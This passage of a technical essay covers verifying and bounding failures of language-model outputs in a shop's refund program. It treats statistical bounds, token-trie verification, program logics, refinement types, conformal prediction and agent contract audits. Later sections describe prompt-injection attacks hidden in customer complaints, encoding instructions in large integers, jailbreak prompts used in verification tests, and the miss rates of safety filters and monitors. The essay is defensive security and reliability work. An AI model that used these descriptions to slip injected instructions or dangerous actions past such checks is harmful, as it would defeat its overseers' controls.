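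For payments, avoiding a wrong but valid value matters more than all of this. A mask is safe when it affects only notation, such as braces and field names, or when earlier fields already determine the value, as when the items come first and determine the refund. When the mask would replace the model's choice with a different one, such as changing 200 to 210 or 250, the program should let the attempt fail. It can then retry once or twice with a specific error message and pass the complaint to an employee if there is still no valid record.

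## Bounding the probability of failure that remains

With a final check, the program never returns an invalid record, so soundness doesn't depend on the probability of failure. The shop still wants to know how often a complaint ends without a record, because an employee then has to handle it. The probability matters more when there is no final check, because it then measures how often the program acts on a value that violates P. An output may go unchecked because a chat assistant displays text while the model is still writing it, because a check takes an hour and is run on only a few outputs, or because someone has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its checks.

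Both figures depend on the probability that a single attempt fails, 1 − p, where p is the validity probability. A refusal or a truncated record counts as a failure. After one attempt, 1 − p is the probability of returning no value if there is a final check, and of returning an invalid value if there is no check.

### What 300 clean outputs prove

Suppose that the shop draws 300 complaints at random, generates one record for each, and finds no violation. If the failure probability were q, the chance of such a clean trial would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

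q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if many shops ran such trials, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true value. For n clean outputs the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean outputs and one in a million requires about three million. A single violation among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

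Statisticians call these Clopper–Pearson bounds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, so the upper bound for 300 clean outputs is 1.2%. It applies this version to many outputs for one fixed prompt, so the result holds only for that prompt. The shop's trial instead bounds the average failure rate over the complaints it drew from. A kind of complaint that makes up 0.5% of the total and always fails has a 22% chance of not appearing in the trial.

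The average failure rate is also a poor guide to how well retries will work. If every complaint has a 1% chance of failing, three independent attempts all fail in one case in a million. If 1% of complaints always fail and the others never do, the average is the same, but retrying achieves nothing. The shop should therefore test the whole procedure, including retries, and count the complaints that end without a record.

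### BEAVER: bounds without a confidence level

Sampling is also a weak way to show that a rare failure can occur. If no sampled output violates P, the lower bound on the failure probability is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a better bound by searching for harmful outputs and adding up their exact probabilities, calculated from the token probabilities. They guide the search with a direction in the network's internal activations. If this direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful outputs, but the sum of their probabilities is still a valid lower bound. The method gives no upper bound, so it cannot show that a model is safe.

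Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound p from both sides. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and have since revised it; the results below come from the revised version. Their verifier stores possible outputs in a token trie, a tree in which each node is a prefix and each branch adds one token. Running the network once on a prefix, which is called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all its branches. The tree has three kinds of leaf:

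- outputs that satisfy P
- outputs that violate P
- unresolved leaves, most of which are unfinished prefixes

The probabilities of all leaves add up to 1. The total probability of the satisfying leaves is a lower bound on p. One minus the total probability of the violating leaves is an upper bound, because every unresolved leaf might still lead to valid outputs.

For a small example with invented figures, let the model write only an amount and the end token, and let P be the range from 1 to 250. The verifier has made three forward passes, on the empty text, on 210 and on 25:

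| Leaf | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 210, end | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | satisfies P |
| 25, end | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 | satisfies P |
| 2100 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | violates P |
| 255 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | violates P |
| 300 | 0.06 | violates P |
| 250 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | unresolved |
| All other first tokens | 0.04 | unresolved |

The verifier can already count the unfinished amounts 2100, 255 and 300 as violations, because no continuation brings them back into range. The satisfying leaves total 0.60 and the violating ones 0.21, so p lies between 0.60 and 0.79. The verifier next runs the network on 250, the most probable unresolved leaf. If the model ends the amount there with probability 0.98 and otherwise adds a digit, the lower bound rises to 0.747 and the upper bound falls to 0.787. These bounds are certain for this prompt, however early the verifier stops.

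BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished prefix, and it stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that extends one prefix at a time and evaluates P only on finished outputs can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. Every such verifier has to extend each unfinished prefix whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only these, because a text is never more probable than its beginning. The theorem does not limit the gap between the bounds, since many improbable prefixes can together hold much of the probability.

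### Results for five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions meant to override the model's safety training. A response violated P if it contained an email address from a leaked collection, insecure code or toxic language. They called a prompt risky if the bounds showed that the probability of a violation was above 10%, safe if the bounds showed that it was not, and undecided otherwise. The table adds up the results for the five models, which gives 1,500 cases per task.

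| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxic language | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity and a few seconds for email addresses. Lowering the tolerance leaves fewer prompts undecided but requires more computation. For the smallest model on the code task, a tolerance 100 times lower reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 but took 28 times as many forward passes.

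The comparison method samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds also hold with certainty. With the same limit on forward passes, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky for toxicity and 1.2 times as many for code. For email addresses, the two methods agreed almost completely, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

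The factor of 7.6 does not apply to ordinary statistical sampling. The limit of 2,500 forward passes allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. For Gemma 3 12B, the average probability of a toxic response was at least 68%, so 78 responses would usually be enough to show with high confidence that the probability exceeds 10%. BEAVER has a large advantage when the result must be certain and the responses vary so much that each sampled one accounts for little of the probability.

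Results that are certain for individual prompts can also support a statistical claim about the collection they came from. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of risky prompts in it. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email collection are risky for each of the five models.

The method requires next-token probabilities, so a customer of a commercial API cannot use it. The published bounds hold for temperature 1, and a shop that samples at 0.3 would need new ones. The number of prefixes to examine also grows quickly with response length and variety. A refund record is mostly fixed notation, so it may be easier to verify than free text of the same length. Even so, a payment program needs a much stricter threshold than 10%. To show that at most 0.1% of outputs fail, the verifier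 would have to confirm valid outputs with a combined probability of at least 99.9%.

### Adding failure probabilities through a program

Many programs call a model more than once. Suppose that a program makes twenty calls, that each fails with probability at most 0.1%, and that one failure is enough to make the program fail. If Eᵢ is the event that call i fails, then

Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or E₂₀) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(E₂₀) ≤ 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

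The program therefore fails at most 2% of the time. This inequality, the union bound, holds even if the calls are not independent, because overlap between failures only lowers the true probability. Assuming independence would hardly improve the result. If each call fails exactly 0.1% of the time, the program's failure probability is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%, when the calls are independent, and 0.1% when all twenty always fail together.

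Independence matters far more when a program fails only if several safeguards fail at once. Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors together miss 0.01% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 1% if they overlook the same errors. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that safeguards built on the same language model can fail together. Using different models helps only partly, because they share much of their training data.

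Each call's bound also has to hold for the inputs that the call actually receives. A model may have failed in 0.1% of cases on complaints written by customers but fail more often on summaries written by another model. Bensalem and colleagues give an exact formula that takes this into account:

Pr(all stages succeed) = Pr(1 succeeds) × Pr(2 succeeds, given 1) × Pr(3 succeeds, given 1 and 2)

To estimate the later factors, a tester has to run each stage on what the earlier stages pass to it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) examines the common shortcut of assuming that a second agent's success does not depend on the first's once the handoff between them is valid.

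If the bounds come from samples, their chances of being wrong can also add up, so the confidence that twenty 95% bounds all hold could be much lower than 95%. To have 95% confidence in all of them, the shop needs 99.75% confidence in each, which takes about 6,000 clean outputs per call instead of 3,000. Testing the whole program takes far fewer runs, since 149 clean ones are enough to bound its failure probability at 2%. Separate bounds are worthwhile if several programs use the same call, or if the shop often replaces one part and wants to keep the results for the others.

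### Program logics that carry an error bound

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, turn this addition into rules for proving properties of programs. They write

⊢β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ

if program c, started in any state that satisfies Φ, ends in a state that violates Ψ with probability at most β. The rules determine β from the structure of the program:

| Program | Error bound |
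|---|---|
| c₁ followed by c₂ | β₁ + β₂ |
| if … then c₁ else c₂ | the larger of β₁ and β₂ |
| a loop that runs c at most k times | k · β |

The conditions Φ and Ψ contain no probabilities, so most of the proof is the same as for an ordinary program. The twenty calls become a loop with β = 0.001 and k = 20, which again bounds the probability of failure by 0.02.

The loop rule calculates its bound from the maximum number of iterations, even if the program usually needs fewer. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) gets tighter bounds by representing the permitted error as credits. A proof starts with ε credits and uses them up on steps that may fail. It can divide the credits, save some for later, and use different amounts in different branches. The credits available after a random choice can depend on the outcome, as long as their average does not exceed the credits available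 before it.

Suppose the shop calls the model once for each item in a complaint, and 60% of complaints concern one item, 30% two and 10% three. The average is 1.5 calls, so if each call uses 0.001 credits, 0.0015 credits are enough. The loop rule would require 0.003. But the lower figure depends on the mix of complaints. If a customer always complains about three items, the probability of failure for each of those complaints can be as high as 0.003.

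Aguirre and colleagues give one version of the logic for partial correctness and another for total correctness. In the second, running forever counts as a failure and also uses up credits. If a proof in that version works for every starting amount of credits above zero, the program terminates with probability 1. They use this argument for programs that retry until a value passes a check.

A later extension, *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), covers programs that run unknown code. In one example, an adversary tries to guess a number that the program draws at random from N + 1 possibilities. The proof shows that the guess is right with probability at most 1/(N + 1), whatever the adversary's code does. This bound holds because the adversary cannot influence the draw, whereas a customer who writes a language model's prompt does, since the prompt determines the probabilities of all outputs.

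### A refinement type with an error budget

A refinement type could carry such a bound next to its predicate. The notation here is hypothetical:

```
draft : Complaint → {r : Record | 1 ≤ r.refund ≤ 250} error ≤ 0.001
```

The function "draft" calls the model without a final check, and its result violates the predicate with probability at most 0.001. A type checker could track these error bounds with only a few changes to the usual rules. A type with predicate P and error ε is a subtype of one with predicate Q and error δ if P implies Q and ε ≤ δ. When one function uses the result of another, their errors add up. Adding a final check to "draft" changes its result type to "a valid record or Failure" with error zero, and 0.001 then bounds the probability of Failure.

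The closest precedent is the language Rely, from Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard (2013), in *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*. It is for processors that save energy but occasionally calculate or store a wrong value. A programmer can declare

```
int<0.99*R(x, y)> f(int x, int y, int z)
```

which means that the result is correct with a probability of at least 99% of the probability that x and y were both correct on entry. "Correct" here means equal to the result on perfect hardware, not that the result satisfies a predicate. The checker proves the declaration before the program runs, using a table of how reliably the hardware performs each operation. If errors can accumulate in a loop without a fixed limit, it assigns the affected variables a reliability of zero.

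In *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System*, Kura and Unno (2024) use refinement types to bound averages, such as a program's expected number of steps. They translate the program into one that calculates the average, then give the result a type like {r : real | r ≤ 1}. The same method can bound a failure probability because that probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

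One of Kura and Unno's examples flips a coin until it shows heads and counts the tails. If the number of flips is capped, the average count r rises with the cap, from 0 to 1/2 to 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. The usual typing rule for recursion would accept the false claim that r < 1 for the uncapped program, because r is below 1 at every cap. Kura and Unno therefore allow only predicates that remain true in the limit, such as r ≤ 1. Their checker solved 11 of 14 test problems.

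The types of Toro and colleagues, which list a probability for each kind of result, can also limit how often a program relies on a weak component. In one example, a program calls one of two services, which succeed 90% and 98% of the time, and must succeed at least 95% of the time. It can therefore use the weaker service for at most 37.5% of calls. A shop that divides complaints between a cheap model and a better one could calculate its limit the same way.

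All these systems need initial figures for the basic operations. Rely gets them from the hardware specification, but nobody can supply similar figures for a language model, because its failure probability depends on the prompt. A function type covers every possible complaint, whereas a bound from 300 random complaints covers only the average failure probability. BEAVER's bounds cover one prompt each. The type of "draft" would therefore have to include the distribution of complaints for which the shop measured the 0.001. The checker could then verify the addition, but the measurement would remain an assumption.

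### Conformal guarantees and adversarial inputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for predictions whose correctness a program cannot check, such as whether a refund is the one the customer is owed. It returns a set of candidates that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. For a 95% guarantee, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. It collects 99 past complaints with known correct refunds.
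2. For each one, it calculates a score that is high if the model considers the correct refund unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as a threshold.
4. For a new complaint, it returns every refund whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the new complaint is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 complaints is equally probable, the score of its correct refund is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any model. But the guarantee applies to the set, which may contain several refunds. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) similarly samples several responses and guarantees that at least one is probably acceptable.

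The 95% is an average over complaints. It would still be 95% if the set always contained the correct refund for 90% of complaints but only half the time for the other 10%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) warns that performance can be systematically worse on the inputs that matter most for safety. An exact guarantee for every individual input, without assumptions about the data, would require uselessly large sets. A shop can get separate guarantees for groups it defines in advance, such as complaints about damaged goods, but it has to know which groups matter.

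The guarantee fails if an adversary chooses the inputs. In the example, a customer who discovers the difficult tenth of complaints can send only complaints of that kind, and the set will then contain the correct refund half the time. The argument about ranks no longer applies because the new complaints are not exchangeable with the 99 old ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) demonstrates such an attack, in which an adversary exploits social conformity to shift the data away from the calibration examples.

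The 1% bound from 300 random complaints also doesn't hold for the same customer. With a final check, the customer can send many more cases to the shop's employees but cannot get a 300-dollar refund.

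## Checking that the predicate covers what security requires

A customer who should get 40 dollars for item A may still receive 250. The amount lies between 1 and 250, so the final check accepts it. If the record lists all three items, it also satisfies the stricter predicate. Soundness, completeness and the bounds on failure all concern the predicate P, so they hold even if P omits a condition the shop needs.

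### The data that each condition needs

The range from 1 to 250 depends only on the value, so a program can check it from the record alone. Most of the shop's other conditions relate the record to data outside it, so checking them requires that data too.

| Condition on | Example | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The value alone | The refund is an integer from 1 to 250 | The record |
| The order | The refund equals the sum of the chosen items' prices | The order's price list |
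| The request | The record lists the items the customer complained about | The complaint, in a form a program can compare |
| Permissions | The order belongs to this customer, who has had no refund for these items yet | The customer's login and the payment history |
| The facts | Item A arrived broken | Evidence such as a photo or the returned item |

One refinement type can combine several of these conditions. In hypothetical notation:

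```
ask : u:User → o:{v : Order | v.owner = u} → Complaint →
      {r : Record | r.items ⊆ o.items − o.refunded
                    and r.refund = total(r.items)} or Failure
```

The guarantee now depends on where u and o come from. The program must take u from the customer's login and o from its own database. If it took the customer's name from the complaint, anyone could claim to own the order, and the record would still pass. Two requests for item A that arrive together could also both pass, so the payment program has to check the list of refunded items and update it in a single step.

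If the customer ticks the broken items on a web page, comparing the record with the request only requires comparing two sets. If the customer writes free text, a model has to work out which items the text concerns, and the check is only as reliable as that model. The shop has no data on whether item A really arrived broken until someone inspects it.

Several experiments from 2026 show that checking only the value can still allow unauthorized actions. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) examined 192 cases in which untrusted text could influence the fields that control an action. Enforcing a schema kept the agent from using malicious destinations, but in every case untrusted text still determined the controlling fields and an unauthorized action followed. The paper's check requires each such field to come from an authorized source or be explicitly released for that use. In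 a separate test, this check rejected all 20 attacks and accepted all 6 legitimate cases.

Checking that the type of action is permitted is not enough either. In 629 runs under attack, *SecureClaw* (2026) found three remaining failures in which the type of action was permitted but the attacker had chosen the person it was aimed at. A refund check therefore has to cover the customer, the order and the account that receives the money, as well as the amount.

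Checking the source of information can cause correct decisions to be withheld. In a pilot with two synthetic workflows, *Poisoned into Action* (2026) tested a source check that blocked the one wrong action in its condition but also withheld 16 correct decisions. A correction to the check restored 12 of them.

### Comparing the contract a program needs with the one it has

Reading a program's code shows which checks it contains, but not which necessary checks are missing. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for missing checks in 40 popular open-source agent systems. They examined 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. For each one, they compared the contract (the set of conditions) the program needs with the one it enforces. A condition may apply before the call, to the request itself, or to the reply.

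Weng and colleagues also give each condition one of three levels of assurance:

| Level | Meaning | Refund example | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never verifies it | The prompt asks for at most 250 dollars | A model error or an instruction hidden in the complaint |
| Code-checked | The program tests the value and rejects or repairs it | The final check compares the amount with 250 | A bug in the check |
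| Capability-bound | The call has no means of violating the condition | The model only picks items, and the program looks up the prices | Nothing, if the boundary itself is correct |

If a helper function moves a numeric bound from the schema into a field's description, only the prompt enforces that bound unless the program also validates the reply. A token mask comes close to the capability-bound level because the model cannot write a blocked token, but an error in the grammar can still let a bad value through.

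Someone who reads the code before deciding what it should check tends to overlook the same things as its programmers. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four model agents with separate contexts:

1. The specification agent reads the code and describes what the call must achieve, what its inputs are, and how the program uses the reply. Every statement must stay true if someone replaces the current prompt, schema, parser and checks.
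2. The derivation agent sees only this description. It lists ways the call could fail and proposes conditions to prevent them. A condition needs a concrete example of a failure that would occur without it, must not reject legitimate replies, and must not follow from the other conditions.
3. The extraction agent sees only the code and lists the conditions that the program enforces.
4. The comparison agent decides whether the code meets each expected condition at the right point, at the required level of assurance, and on every path.

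For the refund record, the description from step 1 might be "decide which items to refund for this complaint". It would not mention the range from 1 to 250, so the derivation agent would have to work out what could go wrong without it, and might produce the condition that the items match the complaint.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

The 496 call sites produce 917 outputs. Of these, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code themselves. No person sees 73% of these outputs before they take effect.

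Only 26 of 492 call sites (5.3%) meet their whole contract, although 82% have code that checks something before the call and something after it. The programs fail to meet 63% of the expected conditions, and the median call site meets a third of its contract. In most cases the program checks the right property, but only for some values or on some paths. Conditions on the reply are unmet most often, at 72%.

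STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Masking could restrict the reply to the two permitted answers, and the code should treat anything except "Yes." as a rejection.

An optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a similar flaw. It approves an action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. The refund function "ask" avoids this by returning a failure that the calling program must handle.

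Such errors can occur without an attacker. In all five runs of one test, JARVIS, a system that selects tools for a task, chose a tool that was not on its list of candidates. The tool existed elsewhere in the catalogue, so checking that the name was real would not have caught the error.

The figure of 5.3% does not mean that an attacker could exploit the other 94.7% of call sites. A single unmet condition is enough for a call site to miss its contract, and many of these conditions concern quality or have no effect on security. Weng and colleagues followed the gaps further by hand:

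| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Unmet conditions, out of 2,699 expected | 1,697 |
| Conditions for outputs through which a bad value can cause harm | 290 |
| Conditions that would block or narrow that path | 114 |
| Separate mechanisms behind these 114 gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that triggered at run time | 38 |
| Mechanisms for which a code fix stopped the original exploit | 38 |
| Mechanisms for which the fix left no variant or related path open | 23 |

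The fixes ranged from 1 to 366 lines of code. The 15 incomplete fixes included cases that require a judgment about meaning or a stronger sandbox. In 15 of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, the model or one of the service's safety mechanisms had blocked output of the harmful value. Such a program could become vulnerable when its operator switches to another model, even if the code stays the same.

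### How far to trust the expected contracts

All four agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may miss the same failures. The study undercounts gaps if the derivation agent leaves a failure out of the expected contract, and overcounts them if the agent includes unnecessary requirements.

Three authors made 17,428 judgments of the agents' work. Two labelled each item independently, and the third settled 604 disagreements. Those who reviewed the expected contracts could not see the code. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for very uneven labels, was between 0.91 and 0.99. Cohen's kappa, which is more commonly used, was as low as 0.33 for whether a description was free of implementation details. Kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement when almost every item gets the same label, as here. But in that case, high agreement on the many good descriptions is weak evidence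 that the reviewers would recognize the few bad ones. The reviewers were also correcting a model's proposals, which is easier to do superficially than writing a contract from scratch.

Two results make it less likely that the method produced the gaps. Excluding the 48 descriptions that reviewers had flagged for implementation details changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. The run-time tests recorded whether each mechanism triggered, so they did not depend on the agents' opinions. These tests used one substitute model and at most ten phrasings per mechanism, so they show that a failure can occur but not how often it does in normal use.

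The 63% is therefore an estimate that depends on what the agents and reviewers considered necessary, but the 38 triggered mechanisms are firm evidence that some of the omissions matter.

A shop can follow the same procedure on a small scale by asking someone who has not seen the schema to write down the conditions a refund record must satisfy. It should then test the resulting predicate on both correct and incorrect records, especially if a model wrote the checking code. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 222 model-written checks under several conditions, and in each condition 68 to 75 of them rejected every test case, including the correct ones. Such a check would pass any test that used only invalid refunds.

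### What a narrow type does against injected instructions

A complaint can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker places in data a model will read. For example, it might tell the model to ignore the shop's rules and approve a full refund. The danger grows if the model that reads the complaint passes free text to another model with access to payments, because that text can include the instruction.

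A narrow type limits how much information can reach the second model. An integer from 1 to 250 carries at most log₂ 250 ≈ 7.97 bits, and a choice among seven possible sets of items carries at most 2.8 bits. A string of 200 printable characters can carry more than 1,300 bits, enough for a detailed new instruction. The second model may receive 210 or 250, but neither number is an instruction.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, build agents on this principle. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted data but cannot act on it, so it passes values to a privileged agent, which can act but never sees the data. The quarantined agent may pass only integers, decimal numbers, truth values, and choices from a list the programmer wrote in advance, or records and short arrays of these.

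They tested three applications:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent reads an email conversation and passes on proposed meeting times from a fixed list. The description of the meeting travels in a sealed variable, which the program can copy into the calendar but the privileged agent cannot read.
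- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and passes on a bug category and the numbers of suspicious files and lines. Another agent, which has not seen the report, writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge returns only the number of the best one.

| Application | Attacks that succeed, ordinary agent | Attacks that succeed, separated agents | Tasks solved, ordinary agent | Tasks solved, separated agents |
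|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

In the experiments, usefulness without an attack hardly changed for shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or times contain most of what the privileged agent needs. It fell by a third for bug fixing, because a bug report often explains the problem in words that no list of categories can replace. Finding a suitable set of fields for bug fixing also took a lot of testing. *Twin Agent* (2026) lists several designs for separating privileges, including restricted data types and fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data.

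The tests used one injected text per application, so the zeros alone are modest evidence. The design is a stronger argument, because no free text from the attacker reaches the privileged agent as long as the types hold. Jacob and colleagues rely on the providers' structured output modes, which do not cover refusals, so the program has to check each value's type before passing it on.

The types also have to be narrow enough to keep an attacker from encoding text in a value. A plain integer has no upper limit, and one with 300 digits carries about 1,000 bits, enough to encode a sentence. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays to prevent such encodings, and a refinement type can do the same for integers by bounding each number. The number of bits also grows with repeated calls, since a hundred refund amounts can together carry nearly 800 bits if one model reads them all.

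### What an attacker can still do within the type

The number of bits in a returned value limits how much an attacker can communicate through it, but not how much damage it can do. For example, an attacker may only want to control a Boolean named "approve", which carries one bit.

In the refund example, a manipulated complaint can still make the model write 250 when the correct amount is 40. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their definition of prompt injection because it gives the agent false information without changing its task. They acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the privileged agent this way. Someone who posts many false reviews can shift the median scores, and a misleading bug report can direct the agent to the wrong file.

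A limit of 250 dollars per record does give the shop a worst case to plan for, since one manipulated complaint can cost at most 250 dollars. Ten complaints about the same order could cost 2,500 dollars, because the range check applies to each record separately. The predicate can prevent this by using the payment history to require that an order's total refunds not exceed its price. If an employee reviews refunds above a lower limit, such as 100 dollars, the shop can lose less on any single unreviewed refund.

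Free text is sometimes legitimate in a record, for instance as a short explanation for the employee. The shop can keep that field in a sealed variable that people can read but no other model does. The employee may still believe a false explanation, so they should also see the original complaint and the order.

### Harmlessness and truth

Some predicates, such as harmlessness and truth, have no complete formal definition. A program can check whether a price quoted to a customer matches the shop's database, but a matching price is still wrong if the database is wrong. Most statements have no such record to compare with, and for harmlessness people don't even agree on what to compare.

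Different definitions of unsafe content can give very different results on the same material. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) applied three moderation models to conversations between therapists and clients. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the annotated material as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialized advice, such as medical or financial advice, which the other two do not treat as a separate category. So most of the difference came from the choice of categories.

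In practice, a learned classifier stands in for the missing definition. This is a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, and it gives each new text a score. Together with a threshold τ, the score provides a predicate that a program can evaluate:

P(x, y) holds if scoreᵥ(x, y) < τ

Here x is the context, such as the user's request, y is the model's output, and v is the version of the classifier. If a program returns y only when P(x, y) holds, the soundness proof still applies. It proves that version v of the classifier scored y below τ in context x, but not that y is harmless. BEAVER's certain bounds for toxic language likewise concern a classifier's verdicts.

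Two error rates measure how far the classifier departs from the intended property. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that it lets through. Both depend on the test examples and on who labelled them.

Anthropic has published such rates for the filter in Claude Code, its coding agent. The filter decides whether a command the model has written may run without a person's approval. The table combines data from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

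| Published | Test cases | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10,000 real actions | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| March | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |
| August | 1,053 cases with a dangerous command | Dangerous action allowed | 11% |
| August | Synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses | Dangerous action allowed | 7%, down from 12% |

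The August figures do not include a new false-positive rate. The sets differ too much for the change from 17% to 11% to show a trend. The 17% is also uncertain, because about nine errors in 52 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%.

The probability that an approved action is dangerous can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on what share of the model's attempted actions are dangerous. In March, the filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and allowed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the filter allows 17 of the 100 dangerous ones and blocks about 400 harmless ones, so about 1 in 5,900 approved actions is dangerous. If 1 action in 10 is dangerous, about 1 in 54 approved actions is dangerous. Retries increase the risk, since a model that attempts three dangerous actions gets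 at least one through in 43% of cases if the filter misses each independently with probability 17%.

A low false-positive rate is not evidence of a low false-negative rate. In the tests in *Safety-Flag* (2026), specialized moderation models raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Results from attack exercises can also be mistaken for false-negative rates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports, for a different filter, a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to defeat the filter. Calculating a false-negative rate would require dividing by the number of harmful outputs among those attempts, not by the number of attempts.

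The predicate also changes whenever someone retrains the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes rewriting the rules behind a classifier, producing new training data from them, and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the system then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The earlier version had deliberately blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless. Because of this safety margin, a blocked text may be harmless. The classifier may also approve harmful text.

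A program that passes filtered text to other components should record the classifier's version and threshold with each result. Naming the type "HarmlessText" would hide both, when the check has established only that, for example, version 3 scored the text below 0.2.
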